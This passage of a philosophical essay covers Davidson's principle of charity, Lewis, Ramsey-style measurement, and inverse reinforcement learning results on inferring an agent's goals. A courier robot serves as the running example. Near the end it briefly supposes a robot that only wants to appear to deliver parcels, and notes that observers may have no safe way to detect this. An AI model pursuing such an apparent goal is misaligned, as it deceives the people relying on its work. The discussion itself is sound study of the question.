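The principle of charity rules out most of the possible attributions by telling an interpreter to choose those that make the agent largely consistent and largely right, by the interpreter's own standards. Davidson distinguishes a pressure towards truth from a pressure towards consistency, and finds similar pressures on desires. When someone seems to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, we suspect that she changed her mind along the way or was comparing more than three things. Charity in this sense differs from kindness, because an interpreter can look for generous or ungenerous explanations of someone's motives only after working out most of what that person believes and wants.

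This is why Davidson doesn't think charity is optional. An interpreter can't test whether people are largely rational without first identifying some of their beliefs, and she can't identify any without assuming that they mostly fit together. Dennett's observer also starts by assuming rationality, but she can treat this as a strategy that might not work.

A critic might accept that interpreters need charity but deny that minds need to be rational, since some creature might have thoughts that nobody could ever work out. Davidson rules this out, saying that "what we could not interpret is not thought". He argues that we have no idea of what beliefs are "really" like apart from our best interpretation. But representationalists do have one, since they think that beliefs are inner states with a certain role in a system's processing. This makes the argument from holism the stronger of the two, because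 it concerns what makes something a belief about ice, whether or not anybody is trying to interpret it.

### How much rationality the argument requires

In 1970, Davidson told interpreters to look for a theory that makes a person "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two readings of this advice. On the strong reading, we should attribute as much consistency and truth as we can. On the weak reading, an agent needs only a core of basic logical and conceptual connections, and beyond that we should avoid attributing errors we can't explain.

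Holism supports only the weak reading. Stich's engineer Oscar failed to see that his data implied that an explosion was likely, but nobody takes this as a reason to doubt that he believed the data. Similarly, a courier robot may know where forty offices are without having worked out the shortest route round them all. But if it saw no conflict between the recipient being in office 214 and her being in another building, we would have reason to doubt that it believed she was in 214. Davidson accepts that a person can believe something and fail to believe one of its consequences. He says our doubt about an interpretation should grow with how striking the contradiction is.

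In *Belief, Rationality, and Psychophysical Laws*, Jackman accuses Davidson of switching between the two readings when it suits him. He criticizes Davidson's argument that no strict law could connect types of brain state with types of belief. Jackman imagines a "cerebroscope" that can describe anyone's brain in as much detail as we like. Suppose it always finds a certain brain state in people who believe that rhubarb is nourishing. Davidson would say that this correlation could break down at any time. If the device found the state in somebody who couldn't reasonably hold the belief, the demand for rationality would stop us attributing the belief to her, even though she had the brain state.

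Jackman replies that this depends on how much rationality we demand. If we demand a lot, we don't always withdraw an attributed belief that falls short. People often hold beliefs that conflict with distant consequences of their other beliefs, so we could still trust the cerebroscope. If we demand very little, we might have to withdraw the belief, but the brain's organisation could guarantee that the problem never comes up. The philosopher Brian Loar, for example, proposed fifteen simple constraints. One is that anyone who believes that neither p nor q is true does not believe p and does not believe q. A physical system could satisfy constraints like this, and a cerebroscope that looked for such systems would never report a belief that broke them.

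The dilemma is a good one, but Davidson has a partial reply. He denied that there is any definite list of basic principles of rationality, and if he was right, Loar's fifteen may not capture even the core. The thesis that believers must be largely rational survives either way, because it needs only the weak reading. But the weak reading is much less useful to someone in the corridor, who can infer from it that a robot with beliefs won't be completely incoherent, but not that it will take the best route or go to the charger in time. Anyone who cites Davidson to show that a machine with goals must pursue them efficiently relies on the strong reading, which his argument doesn't establish.

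### How a largely rational mind can be irrational

Davidson accepted that people can be irrational. He was interested in cases where someone falls short of her own standards, which he thought we can recognise only if she mostly meets them. For example, we can say that people get Wason's card problem wrong only if we assume they understood it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar reply to the philosopher John Campbell, who uses examples of beliefs with irrational effects to argue against constitutive rationality. It argues that each example starts with a belief someone has already identified, which took a good deal of charity.

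Davidson often discusses two principles. Under the principle of total evidence, we should accept the hypothesis best supported by all our available evidence. Under the principle of continence, we should act on our judgement of what is best, all things considered. He breaks the principle of continence when he stays up late arguing about politics with a friend. He badly wants to set the friend straight, which gives him a reason to go on. But he knows he won't change the friend's mind, he isn't enjoying himself, and he thinks he has better reasons to stop.

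A mistake isn't automatically irrational. Davidson once came home and walked into the house next door by mistake. He wasn't surprised to find his neighbour's wife there, because she often visited. When he noticed that the furniture was different, he supposed that his wife had been rearranging it. He realised where he was only when he saw that the room was a mirror image of his own. He had not believed anything against what he took to be the evidence, because it hadn't occurred to him that he was in the wrong house. But he also thought that strange explanations ought to make a person consider other hypotheses, and by that standard he had been too slow. A courier robot that gets out of the lift on the wrong floor, and concludes from every nameplate that another employee has moved office, makes the same sort of mistake.

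It can be hard to show that someone's preferences are inconsistent by her own standards. Davidson imagines a person choosing between a large house for $1,000 a month, a medium one for $800 and a small one for $600. She prefers the large to the medium and the medium to the small, because each step up in size is worth the extra $200. But she prefers the small to the large, because $400 is too much. When he tells her this is inconsistent, she says she prefers the small house to the large one only if the medium one isn't available. Davidson decides that he should never have tried to get her to accept the principles of decision theory, because everyone with preferences already follows them for the most part. But her reply isn't obviously confused, and it leaves him without a clear case of inconsistency.

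Self-deception is a further difficulty because it seems to involve believing something and its opposite at once. In another of Davidson's examples, Carlos has failed his driving test twice and his instructor is discouraging. He knows the evidence points to a third failure. The thought is painful, so he dwells on his charm and on the fact that he knows the examiner, and he comes to believe that he will pass. He keeps looking for comfort because he is still aware of the bad evidence.

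Davidson's solution is that Carlos can believe he will pass, and also believe he will fail, without believing that he will both pass and fail. The two beliefs belong to different parts of his mind. Each part is fairly consistent, and a wish in one can cause a belief in another without being a reason for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* illustrates this with one of his examples. If I grow a beautiful flower because I want you to come into my garden, my desire may cause you to crave a look at it, but my desire isn't a reason for your craving.

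A courier robot's route planner, for example, might record the lift as broken while its scheduler records it as working, because nobody wrote any code to compare them. We can then describe the robot as having two sensible parts that are badly connected. But an interpreter who can add parts whenever she likes can make anything look rational. Davidson saw that if we explain irrationality too well, we turn it into a hidden form of rationality, and if we attribute it too freely, we lose the background of rationality that allowed us to recognise it.

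Gibson argues that a part of the mind could be completely irrational. His example is Freud's id, which Freud thought responsible for infantile wish-fulfilment. Gibson claims only that science could discover something like this, not that Freud was right. Such a discovery would refute the claim that each part must be fairly consistent, and Gibson thinks it would threaten weaker forms of charity too. A defender of charity could answer that we know what the id wishes for only through its connections with the rest of the person, who is mostly rational.

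### What a computer would need in order to think

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, and tries to tell which is which. In a 1990 essay, Davidson simplified the test by removing the person, so that the interrogator has to decide only whether a single object is thinking.

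Davidson accepts that if the object gives sensible answers in good English, thought must be responsible. But the thought may have been the programmer's. A programmer who understands English could connect words to each other in the right ways, so that the object produces the right words without meaning anything by them. The interrogator can't tell whether the object means anything by its words, because she can't see how they are connected to things in the world. Davidson therefore objects that Turing's test shows the interrogator too little of the object's outward behaviour, whereas the usual objection is that the test looks only at outward behaviour.

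He would therefore put the object where the interrogator can watch it respond to things that she can see too. The courier robot meets this requirement, because anyone can follow it down the corridor, move a nameplate and see how it responds.

But Davidson also thinks that an object needs the right history to have thoughts. A man who has only ever met "cogs", which look exactly like dogs but aren't dogs, makes a mistake when he first sees a dog and says "That's a dog", because his word applies to cogs. A computer with no experience of dogs at all has still less basis for meaning anything by "dog", even if its program and sensors make it say "That's a dog" at all the right moments. In a companion essay of the same year, Davidson supposes that lightning strikes a log in a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical copy of him. The copy seems to recognise his friends and to speak English,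 but Davidson says it has no thoughts because it has never learned anything from contact with the world.

According to the companion essay, a thinking thing also needn't have been born and could be made of silicon. Davidson says he wouldn't change his mind about Dennett's mental powers if Dennett turned out to be full of silicon chips. Size and shape matter only if they get in the way of communication. To play chess in the full sense, a computer would need to understand rules, games and winning in general, and to want other things besides. It would also need much of the basic information that people have. Davidson saw no reason in principle why a computer couldn't meet all these conditions, but he thought reading its program would never be enough to show that it had, because a program is a set of rules for handling symbols, and the rules don't specify what the symbols are about.

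The demand for a history is hard to apply to machines because people often copy software. Suppose a courier robot spends a year learning its way around a building, and an engineer then copies its memory into a new robot. The new robot goes to the right doors on its first morning, apparently for the same reasons as the old one. Davidson requires thoughts to trace back to the things they are about, and the copied memories do trace back to this building. But he also says that an artefact must itself have learned from the world, and the new robot hasn't. His essays don't settle the case, though most people would surely say that both robots know their way around the building.

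The history requirement also doesn't follow from the argument about rationality, because the swamp copy's states are rationally connected to each other in the same ways as Davidson's. Someone can accept that beliefs need these connections and reject Davidson's other requirements. She could also accept everything Davidson says about thought and still attribute goals in the thinner sense, which doesn't imply desires or require a particular past.

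### Infants, animals and simple machines

Davidson thought that having any attitudes requires an integrated set of them, and he tied thought closely to language. Many people think these conditions are too intellectual. Strasser and Wilby make this objection in *The AI-Stance*, as part of an argument that some machines are more than tools and less than full agents. They point out that infants and some animals don't meet the conditions, yet show social abilities that strongly suggest they can take part in joint action. If they can, a theory that excludes them is probably wrong, and we shouldn't use it to exclude machines either.

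Strasser and Wilby also object to drawing a sharp line between having some attitudes and having none. They quote Davidson as saying that holism makes this distinction "dramatic". This would seem to require a sudden jump from no thoughts to a whole system of them, both in evolution and in each child's development. They think the change is much more gradual.

This is a strong objection to an all-or-nothing divide, but it isn't clear that Davidson needed one. In his essay on Turing, he says that thoughtfulness is best seen as coming in degrees, as it clearly does when a child grows up. Holism is compatible with this, because a network of attitudes can be small. The courier robot might have a few hundred connected states about rooms, doors, parcels and people, and none about friendship or the weather. We should then be careful in describing its beliefs. Its "recipient" may be little more than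 whoever is supposed to get the parcel, just as Dennett's thermostat has no real concept of heat. As the robot's network grows, we can describe its beliefs more richly.

Strasser and Wilby propose ascribing "minimal agency" to some artificial systems, whose states represent things without belonging to a rich network of states. They don't think the intentional stance suits such systems either, because it works only within the domain they were designed for. We can predict the courier robot by treating it as rational while it delivers parcels, but this tells us very little about what it will do during a fire drill. This is a useful warning about machines, although the evidence from infants and animals shows only that something between a tool and a person is possible, not that any particular machine fits that description.

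### Lewis's constraints

In *Radical interpretation* (1974), Lewis gives rationality a smaller role. According to Stalnaker's *Lewis on Intentionality*, the paper began as a response to Davidson. Lewis imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history, the charge and mass of every particle in him, and what would have happened to him in other circumstances. The problem is to work out from these facts what Karl believes and desires, and what his sentences mean.

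Lewis sets out several principles that a solution has to satisfy together. Under his rationalisation principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should make sense of what he does. Under his version of charity, Karl should believe and desire roughly what we would if we had had his experiences. The other principles concern language. For example, Karl's sentences should have meanings that make him generally truthful, and his beliefs should be the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

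Separating rationalisation from charity is useful because rationalisation alone does little to narrow down an agent's goals. If the courier robot rolls past the recipient's door, its behaviour is rational for a robot that wants to reach the end of the corridor. To apply charity, we also consider the robot's past. It has read the nameplate and received a parcel with the same name on it, so we have reason to think that it knew where to stop and that something went wrong.

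Lewis preferred to work out Karl's attitudes from his behaviour and experience first, and then use those attitudes to interpret his language. This approach lets us credit an infant or a robot with beliefs even if it can't speak. But his principle of charity is hard to apply to machines, because it assumes that Karl shares our basic values. Davidson likewise expects the people we interpret to want warmth, love, security and success. A courier robot presumably wants none of these, and asking what we would want in its place isn't much help. We have to start from what its designers built it to do, as Dennett did.

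Lewis (1983) later said, in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, that he had stated his problem in an "unduly individualistic way", by considering only facts about Karl and not about others of his kind. This matters for machines that come in fleets. Suppose that forty-nine of fifty courier robots go to 214 when their memory entry is 214, but the other one always goes to 215 with the same entry. It would be reasonable to say that the odd one also believes that the recipient is in 214 and has a steering fault. We could say this even if the robot was so erratic that nobody could have worked out its beliefs by watching it alone.

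## Why the same behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and goals

Suppose the courier robot will spend up to 2 units of battery to open the recipient's door. An engineer can find this out by making the door stiffer until the robot gives up. If the robot maximises expected utility, and only battery and deliveries matter to it here, then:

probability that the recipient is in × value of a delivery = 2

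A robot that thinks there is only a 0.2 chance that the recipient is in, but values a delivery at 10 units of battery, will use up to 2 units to attempt the delivery. So will a robot that is 0.8 sure she is in and values a delivery at 2.5 units. This is a case of underdetermination, in which several different sets of beliefs and goals fit all the evidence equally well. The difference matters because the two robots would behave differently elsewhere. If the recipient waved from the far end of a corridor that takes 6 units to cross, only the robot that values a delivery at 10 would go.

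### Separating beliefs from goals with bets

The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out how to separate beliefs from goals in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". He wanted "a purely psychological method of measuring belief", as quoted in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*. According to *Ramsey’s Representation Theorem*, he started with propositions whose truth doesn't matter to the agent in itself, which he called ethically neutral. He used these to measure how much the agent wants various things, then worked out its beliefs.

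The engineer can use a coin toss to test the robot. Rain might not work, because wet floors could slow the robot down. The engineer offers the robot a choice between a bet that wins a delivery on heads and one that wins a delivery on tails. If the robot wants deliveries but doesn't care which bet it gets, it must think heads and tails are equally likely.

She can now use the coin to compare values. Suppose the robot is indifferent between "A if heads, D if tails" and "B if heads, C if tails". Each outcome has a probability of 0.5, so the utilities of A and D must add up to the same total as those of B and C. The gap in utility between A and B therefore equals the gap between C and D (MacBride and Marion, 2019, *Notes to Frank Ramsey*). For example, she can offer the robot a choice between losing 1 unit of battery for certain and tossing the coin to lose either nothing or 2 units. If it is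 indifferent, losing the first unit matters to it as much as losing the second.

Finally, she finds the most battery the robot will use for a coin toss that wins it a delivery on heads. This limit is 5 if the robot values a delivery at 10, and 1.25 if it values one at 2.5. If the limit is 5, a delivery is worth 10 to the robot, and its limit of 2 at the door means that it thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the recipient is in.

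### What representation theorems prove

A representation theorem states when this kind of measurement is possible. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved one for an agent that ranks a very large range of acts. He required that the ranking have no cycles and that, if two acts lead to the same result when it rains, that result not affect which act the agent prefers. If the agent meets these conditions and a few others, there is exactly one set of probabilities, and one utility function apart from the choice of zero and unit, on which it always prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

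This uniqueness depends on assuming that an outcome is worth the same whatever else is true. Suppose the robot values a delivery at 10 when it wins one on a coin toss but at only 2.5 when it finds the recipient at her desk. Its limit of 2 at the door then fits a probability of 0.8. The theorem also assumes expected utility. We would predict the same choices if we said that the robot's confidence is 0.04 and that it multiplies values by the square root of its confidence.

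The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a different version in the 1960s. Their agent ranks propositions by how welcome it would find the news that they are true. This avoids artificial bets, but it usually leaves even the probabilities open. Here are two descriptions of a robot that is waiting to hear how its day will go:

| News | First description | Second description |
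|---|---|---|
| It will deliver the parcel | probability 1/3, value 1 | probability 1/2, value 2/3 |
| Nothing will happen | probability 1/3, value 0 | probability 1/3, value 0 |
| It will get damaged | probability 1/3, value −1 | probability 1/6, value −2 |

The value of less specific news is the average value of the outcomes it allows, weighted by their probability. "It will either deliver the parcel or get damaged" is worth 0 in both descriptions. "It won't get damaged" is worth 0.5 in the first and 0.4 in the second. In both, that is better than nothing happening and worse than a certain delivery. The two descriptions rank every such piece of news in the same order, although they give delivery different probabilities. The Jeffrey–Bolker theorem fixes the probabilities only if the agent's utilities have no upper or lower limit.

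### Adding the meanings of words

Ramsey's method assumes that the agent understands the bets as the experimenter does. If the agent is a person, the experimenter has to explain the bets in words, so she faces the same problem as Davidson's interpreters, who need to know what a speaker believes to work out what he means, and vice versa. In a 1980 essay, Davidson therefore extended the method to include meanings, using as his only starting evidence which of two sentences a speaker would prefer to be true.

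Jeffrey's theory suits this purpose because it needs only a ranking of propositions, and an interpreter can use sentences in their place. Suppose a robot ranks sentences in a code that nobody knows. Whenever it ranks a sentence above a trivial truth, it ranks the same sentence with "nok" attached below that truth. In Jeffrey's theory, "not" behaves this way because the value of a trivial truth is a weighted average of the values of any sentence and its negation. Davidson argued that an interpreter could identify the logical words from patterns like this.

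She could then use Jeffrey's method to work out a probability and a value for each sentence, without knowing what most of the sentences are about. To find that out, she would watch how the probabilities change with the robot's surroundings. If one sentence becomes almost certain whenever the door opens, she would follow the principle of charity and take it to mean that the door is open. Davidson meant this to show how beliefs, desires and meanings could all rest on one kind of evidence, and didn't expect anyone to interpret a real speaker this way.

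All of these methods work only if the agent's preferences are coherent. The forum post *The Next Swan* describes Ramsey as treating expected value as a psychological law that roughly fits how people act. But suppose the robot will give up at most 5 units for a coin toss that wins it a delivery on heads, and at most 6 for a certain delivery. At even odds, the toss suggests that it values a delivery at 10, while the certain delivery suggests 6. The robot might be too confident of heads, or it might combine probabilities and values badly. The engineer can offer it more bets to find out, but she can interpret its choices only by assuming that they are coherent.

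### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to each situation or action, and a program learns a policy that earns a high total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning algorithms, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, instead infer a reward function from a policy. They need a behavioural model, an assumption about how the agent chooses actions given its reward function. The simplest is that the agent always acts optimally.

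Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons. First, no experiment can remove some ambiguities. Some reward functions differ only in their zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as they are for utilities. A reward function that gives the same reward everywhere also fits any behaviour, because an agent that doesn't care what happens may do anything. Second, one environment may not reveal enough. If an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a square marked *x*, it may care only about *x*, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square *y* on one of the shortest paths. An experimenter can find out by moving the walls. If the agent goes to *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* at most 4, she learns something about how the two rewards compare.

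Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can design any environment needs only a few to measure how much an agent values each location. She first has the agent choose between pairs of locations, keeping the ones it picks each time, until she has found the best location. She finds the worst in the same way. For every other location, she offers the agent a choice between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and the worst, and she adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. This resembles Ramsey's method, but she can test many locations at once. With 100 locations and an accuracy of 0.01, she needs about 20 environments.

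The result is encouraging if the robot can be put in a simulator. Amin and Singh acknowledge that it is unrealistic to assume an experimenter can create any environment, so they also tested a method that only moves walls in a 10 × 10 maze. The highest reward was 10, and even the best estimate of the rewards from a single maze was off by more than 5 for at least one square. They assume throughout that the agent acts optimally in every environment.

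### Agents that may be irrational

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent as a reward function combined with a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. They suppose that the observer knows the whole policy, so she can already predict the agent perfectly in every situation and only wants to know its goal.

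They prove that any reward function fits any policy if we choose a suitable planner. Three combinations are especially simple:

- A rational planner with a made-to-measure reward. The robot gets 1 point for whatever it actually does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and it always takes the action with the most points.
- An anti-rational planner with the reward reversed. The robot loses a point for whatever it actually does, and it always takes the action with the fewest points.
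- A planner that ignores reward. The robot gets no points for anything and follows its policy as a reflex.

More sensible descriptions can also be reversed and still fit the same behaviour. If the robot's behaviour is consistent with wanting to deliver parcels and planning fairly well, it is also consistent with wanting them to stay undelivered and planning very badly.

A preference for simple explanations gives us little reason to reject these three combinations, even if they seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function. Suppose the simplest combination that fits the behaviour needs a program of 10,000 bits. Applying its planner to its reward function gives the policy, and an instruction to do this might take another 50 bits. Turning the policy into any one of the three combinations might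 take 50 more, so each needs at most 10,100 bits, only 100 more than the simplest. Reversing the signs of the planner and reward function also adds very little, so we can't use simplicity to tell whether the robot wants to deliver the parcel or wants not to.

These lengths depend on the programming language. Somebody could invent a language in which the correct description is a single character, but Armstrong and Mindermann exclude languages like this as unreasonable. They consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, but this doesn't help, because following a policy as a reflex takes no longer than following it for any other reason. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex doesn't help either, because we could still describe the robot as acting by reflex in some situations and collecting points assigned to fit its behaviour in the rest.

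Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that the description most people would find reasonable is much more complex than these three, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. They offer this as a conjecture, not a proof. Their evidence concerns people. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. This bias seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full description of a person would have to include its exact strength, along with that of many other biases.

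This is plausible for people but much less so for a courier robot. Its software might consist of a short delivery goal and a standard route planner, and these could well be the simplest explanation of its policy. But the part Armstrong and Mindermann did prove would still apply. The reflex and the reversed goal would be about as simple as the true explanation, so a preference for simplicity would give us no good reason to choose among the three.

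### Assumptions that block the theorem

The theorem limits what an observer can infer from behaviour and simplicity alone, so she can avoid that limit by making further assumptions about planners or rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and stress that nobody can derive them from observation alone. They think people must share many of these assumptions, because people often agree about what others want.

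Davidson's thesis that believers must be largely rational is one such assumption, and it rules out the anti-rational planner and the reflex. So does the weaker assumption that a goal is something behaviour is organised to bring about. Ruling them out seems reasonable. We predict the same behaviour whether we call the robot rational or call it anti-rational with a reversed goal. Engineers often write planners that minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward, and nobody thinks their robots are trying to fail. The choice matters if someone wants to help the robot achieve its goal or give it a better planner, because a robot that really had a reversed goal would stop delivering if it were given a rational planner.

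But the robot with points tailored to its behaviour is perfectly rational, so assuming rationality doesn't exclude it. The observer also has to restrict the goals the robot could have. Amin and Singh do this by attaching rewards to locations and keeping those rewards the same when the walls move. A similar restriction is sensible for a courier, whose job is to deliver parcels to people, but less sensible for a dancing robot, whose only aim might be to make certain movements.

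The observer could also look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call his bet. She may want to win his money, or she may want to flatter him by losing. One program for Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 0.5. Another estimates it from Bob's confident behaviour and calls if it is *below* 0.5. Both programs make the same decision on this hand, but anyone who read them would think that Alice wanted money in the first case and wanted to flatter Bob in the second. The observer can infer her goal this way only if labels such as "chance of winning" mean what they appear to mean. The same problem arose with the robot that searched every office except 214, although its memory contained "recipient in 214".

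Ruling out the extreme descriptions still leaves many moderate ones. Suppose the robot often rolls past its charger when its battery is low. It might care less about running out of charge than the engineer assumed, or it might plan only a few steps ahead. Both descriptions make the robot largely rational and give it a sensible goal. To choose between them, the engineer needs a fairly accurate account of how it plans.

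### Getting the model of the agent slightly wrong

Whether an observer can learn about an agent's goals using an inaccurate model of the agent depends on the kind of error. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that an observer who assumes optimal behaviour has no guarantee of a correct inference if her model is wrong in any way. She does better with a noisy model, in which the agent picks better actions more often. Even if the agent doesn't follow the model's formula, she can find out which policies would be best for it, as long as it takes the best actions most often and every other action occasionally. But the standard models, noisy or not, give no such guarantee if she is wrong about how the environment works or about the agent's discount rate, which determines how much less it values a reward for each step it has to wait.

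Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that any error in the discount rate or in the model of the environment, however small, may lead the observer to infer a reward function that is almost unrelated to the true one. Two years earlier, they had presumed that a slightly wrong discount rate would lead to only slightly wrong conclusions.

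Suppose a robot gets a bonus of 90 for entering the lounge and a penalty of 100 for leaving on the next step. If it multiplies rewards by 0.9 for each step of waiting, the penalty counts as 90, so the two cancel out and don't affect its behaviour. If it multiplies by 0.91, the penalty counts as 91, and it loses 1 by going in. If the bonus and penalty are a thousand times bigger, the robot that multiplies by 0.91 loses 1,000, far more than it could gain from a delivery worth 10. An observer who wrongly believes that this robot multiplies by 0.9 will think that the bonus and penalty make no difference to its behaviour. She may therefore include them in the reward function she attributes to the robot, and be badly wrong about its goals.

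However, nobody would seriously attribute this scheme to a courier robot. Skalse and Abate prove that small errors can have drastic effects, but they don't estimate how often this happens. They suggest that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid the problem. For example, if the observer knows that the robot gets a reward only for the step in which it hands over the parcel, a wrong discount rate may do no harm.

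### Predicting an agent whose goal is known

An observer who knows an agent's goal may still not know enough about its beliefs to predict its behaviour in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an agent maximises a utility the observer can measure, and that it correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where she has watched it.

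Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It has learned how often each treatment works and how the results vary with patients' blood pressure. A hospital wants to use it for patients who all take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the disease that fit everything the AI has seen. In the first, treatment 1 works for 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the second, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. The AI could be relying on either model, so an observer can't tell which treatment it will choose. The models can disagree because patients who already had this blood pressure may respond differently from those who have it only because of the drug.

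Sometimes the observer can rule out a choice. Suppose the courier robot chooses between two routes in a building where the fire doors are open on 90% of trips. On route A, the doors are open and the robot arrives on time on 80% of all trips. On route B, the figure is 30%. Now the building manager fixes the doors open permanently. We don't know how the robot would have done on the other 10% of trips if the doors had been open. At worst, it would have been late on all of them on route A, so its on-time rate there would still be 80%. At best, it would have been on time on all of them on route B, for a rate of 40%. Route A is therefore the better choice under any beliefs that fit what the robot has seen. If the doors had usually been closed, the same reasoning might not have ruled out either route.

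Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can't rule out anything if she and the agent know that part of the environment will change but not how. She also learns less if the agent's real goal only resembles the one she can measure. In the medical example, she can infer that the AI expects treatment 1 to do at most 40 percentage points worse than treatment 0. If the AI is instead pursuing its own idea of health, which counts as healthy at least 90% of the patients who do well on her measure, this limit rises to 64 points. If she doesn't know how the two are related, it rises to 100 points, so she learns nothing.

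### Indeterminacy

More evidence, such as a coin toss for the robot at the door or a trial of the medical AI on the new patients, could settle many of these cases. In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that sometimes several interpretations would fit even all possible evidence. He imagined a linguist who hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as before, but he would have to translate "same", and he could adjust that translation to suit his theory. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right. This claim, known as indeterminacy, is stronger than underdetermination,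 which allows for a right answer that the evidence doesn't reveal.

Davidson accepted some indeterminacy but thought it no more worrying than the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius, which give different numbers for the same temperature. His comparison fits the two descriptions of the robot waiting for news, because they rank everything in the same order, but not the two robots at the door, which would pay different amounts for the same coin toss.

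*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, applies the problem to the philosopher David Chalmers's proposal to interpret AI systems by their propositional attitudes, ideally with a continuous log of what a system believes and wants. According to the abstract, several incompatible sets of attitudes might satisfy every constraint on interpretation, perhaps even if we require the agent to be ideally rational. There might then be no unique sequence of attitudes to record, and what the log contains would depend on the interpreter's choices. This could matter for safety, because whether an agent is trustworthy seems to depend on what it believes and wants.

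The abstract doesn't give two such sets of attitudes for any actual AI agent, and rival interpretations of Quine's kind seem harmless. If the courier robot reliably gives parcels to the right people, it doesn't matter whether its map represents people or brief stages of people. It would matter a great deal whether the robot wanted to deliver parcels or only to appear to deliver them. This is a case of underdetermination, because those two goals would lead to different behaviour in at least some situations, though the observer may have no safe way to create those situations.

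The abstract concludes that we must either reject interpretationism or justify constraints on rationality or behaviour strict enough to pick out a single set of attitudes. Anyone who relies on constraints of ideal rationality will have to say what it requires.

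## Whether the principles of rationality can be written down

A complete theory of ideal rationality would be a set of principles that determines what it is rational to think and do for every combination of evidence, beliefs and goals. Uncodifiability is the thesis that no fixed set of principles can do this.

Suppose the fire alarm goes off while the courier robot is carrying a parcel to office 214. An observer with a complete theory of rationality could work out what the robot ought to do next from its beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do it. The philosophers John McDowell, William Child and Jane Heal have each given reasons to think that no observer will ever have such a theory.

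### Correcting our idea of what makes sense

In *The Constitutive Ideal of Rationality*, McDowell (1998) distinguishes two ways of making sense of things. We can fit an event into a regularity, as when we learn that the robot always stops within a second of a siren. Or we can see it as part of the life of an agent trying to live up to an ideal of rationality, which is how McDowell thinks we understand people. In a 1985 paper, he had argued that nobody can write this ideal down as a permanent list of principles, because we may always discover that our grasp of it was wrong.

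Suppose that when the alarm sounds, the robot is two metres from the recipient, who is standing in her doorway. It backs into an alcove and waits there with the parcel. This baffles the observer, who assumes that an agent should take any step that achieves its goal with almost no drawback. Then people start rushing down the corridor, and she sees the point of keeping it clear. McDowell thinks that when we come to understand somebody after a struggle like this, sometimes we have only put into words a principle we already accepted, but sometimes we become convinced that our conception of rationality "needed correcting". If so, we may have to revise any list of principles we write today, and we can't tell in advance how.

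This is hard to believe about elementary logic. Nobody expects to discover that someone who believes "A and B" needn't believe A. But McDowell's broad conception of rationality covers how to weigh evidence, how to act on all of one's reasons, and even what is worth wanting, and discoveries seem more likely in those areas.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains these cases more simply. The observer has learned something new about the agent or its surroundings, or has noticed the importance of something she already knew. For example, she may have learned that the robot has a second goal, to keep out of people's way, without changing her principles. This is probably right about most everyday surprises, but standards of reasoning do sometimes change. Hardly anybody before the seventeenth century had a mathematical theory of probability, and its inventors seem to have given people a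 new way to reason about chance, not just new information about dice.

Even if McDowell is right, the principles need not have exceptions. The list of principles could change every century and still contain only exact rules at each stage. His view also fits awkwardly with Davidson's thesis that a system must be largely rational to have beliefs at all. If the ideal can lie far beyond anything people have grasped, people might rarely live up to it, and then living up to it could hardly be a condition of having thoughts.

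### Rules that hold only for the most part

Child's (1993) argument in *Anomalism, uncodifiability, and psychophysical relations* depends on what our principles are like now, whether or not we later correct them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that the generalisations we use to understand each other are rules of thumb, and that applying one takes more detail about the context than an exceptionless principle could include.

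The observer might start with the rule that the robot should take the parcel to the recipient by the shortest open route. If the alarm rings, the robot should stop and keep out of the way. But if the alarm is only the weekly test, it should carry on. If the parcel contains an inhaler for someone having an asthma attack, the robot should carry on even in a real fire, unless it would block the only exit. Each amendment is sensible, and it is easy to think of another.

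McDowell had already made a similar point about ethics in *Virtue and Reason* (1979). However carefully someone wrote down her idea of what virtue requires, she would find cases where applying the rules mechanically seemed wrong. This need not mean that she had changed her mind, because no set of rules could have expressed her view in the first place.

Child also argues that people have no fixed set of ends that they pursue in every choice. When they choose between theories, they care about simplicity, scope and consistency, but no formula combines these. The courier robot could be an exception, because its designers may have given it fixed penalties for lateness and for using battery charge. But neither penalty determines how bad it is to block a fire exit. If the designers left that out, the robot's goals don't settle whether it should move.

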